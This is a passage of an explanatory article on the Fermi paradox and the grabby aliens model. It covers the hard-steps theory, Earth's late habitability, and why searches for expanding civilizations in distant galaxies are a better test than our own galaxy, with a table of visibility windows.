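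An evolutionary event that seems to have happened only once was not necessarily improbable. The first organisms to acquire an ability may take all the opportunities it offers, leaving no chance for others to evolve it. Earlier cases may also have died out without leaving fossils. For example, biologists long believed that complex cells had captured a photosynthetic bacterium and turned it into a permanent part of themselves only once, more than a billion years ago. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar around 100 million years ago, and only three photosynthetic species of it are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know it had happened twice.

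Mills and colleagues suggest that humans appeared late in Earth's habitable life because conditions suited us only then. The early planet's air contained almost no oxygen, so animals and humans could not have lived there. The researchers offer this as a testable alternative to the hard steps and do not claim to have disproved them.

If they are right, our date in cosmic history may not be surprising, and there is much less for the grabby aliens model to explain. The absence of visible expanders doesn't show whether technological species are rare or are common but rarely expand. The second becomes more likely if, as their theory holds, planets like Earth tend to produce species like ours once conditions allow. Finding that life began independently on Mars would also make it more likely, by showing that at least the origin of life is easy. Neither discovery would settle the matter, since technological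 species could still be rare if Earth-like planets are uncommon or if such species soon die out.

### Why distant galaxies are a better test

Wright and colleagues suggested in 2014 that our existence might be possible only in a galaxy that nobody else has settled. If so, civilizations could still be common in the universe, and astronomers could check by looking for them in other galaxies.

A simple calculation shows how much distance helps. If expanders set out from a distance D at speed v, light from their first settlements reaches us after D/c, where c is the speed of light, and the expanders themselves arrive after D/v. We can see them without being overrun only during the time between,

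D/v − D/c.

The table gives the length of that period, ignoring the expansion of the universe and any stops on the way.

| Distance of the starting point | At 10% of light speed | At 50% | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 light-years (our galaxy) | 450,000 years | 50,000 years | 5,600 years | 500 years |
| 100 million light-years | 900 million years | 100 million years | 11 million years | 1 million years |
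| 1 billion light-years | 9 billion years | 1 billion years | 110 million years | 10 million years |

In our own galaxy, even slow expanders would be visible for less than half a million years before they reached us, a tiny part of the galaxy's history. We should therefore expect to see no expansion under way here, whether or not expansions are common elsewhere. A billion light-years away, expanders moving at a tenth of the speed of light could have been spreading for most of the history of the universe without reaching us. If they were common and used much of their galaxies' starlight, we should see them. Expanders that never leave their own galaxy could not have prevented our existence unless that galaxy was ours, so we can fairly test for them even in a neighbouring galaxy.

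The survey by Curtis and colleagues, which found no warm swarms in 129 nearby galaxies, is therefore better evidence than Fact A about what civilizations usually do. They also report that Lacki's 2016 search for completely enclosed, very cold galaxies could have detected an enclosed galaxy like the Milky Way up to 700 megaparsecs (about 2.3 billion light-years) away. At such distances the observer effect matters little unless expanders travel between galaxies at nearly the speed of light.

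But looking farther also means looking further back in time. Astronomers see a galaxy 2.3 billion light-years away as it was about 2 billion years ago, when its inhabitants had had less time to evolve and spread. If most civilizations are as young as ours, a perfect survey at that distance would find nothing, even if they later expanded.
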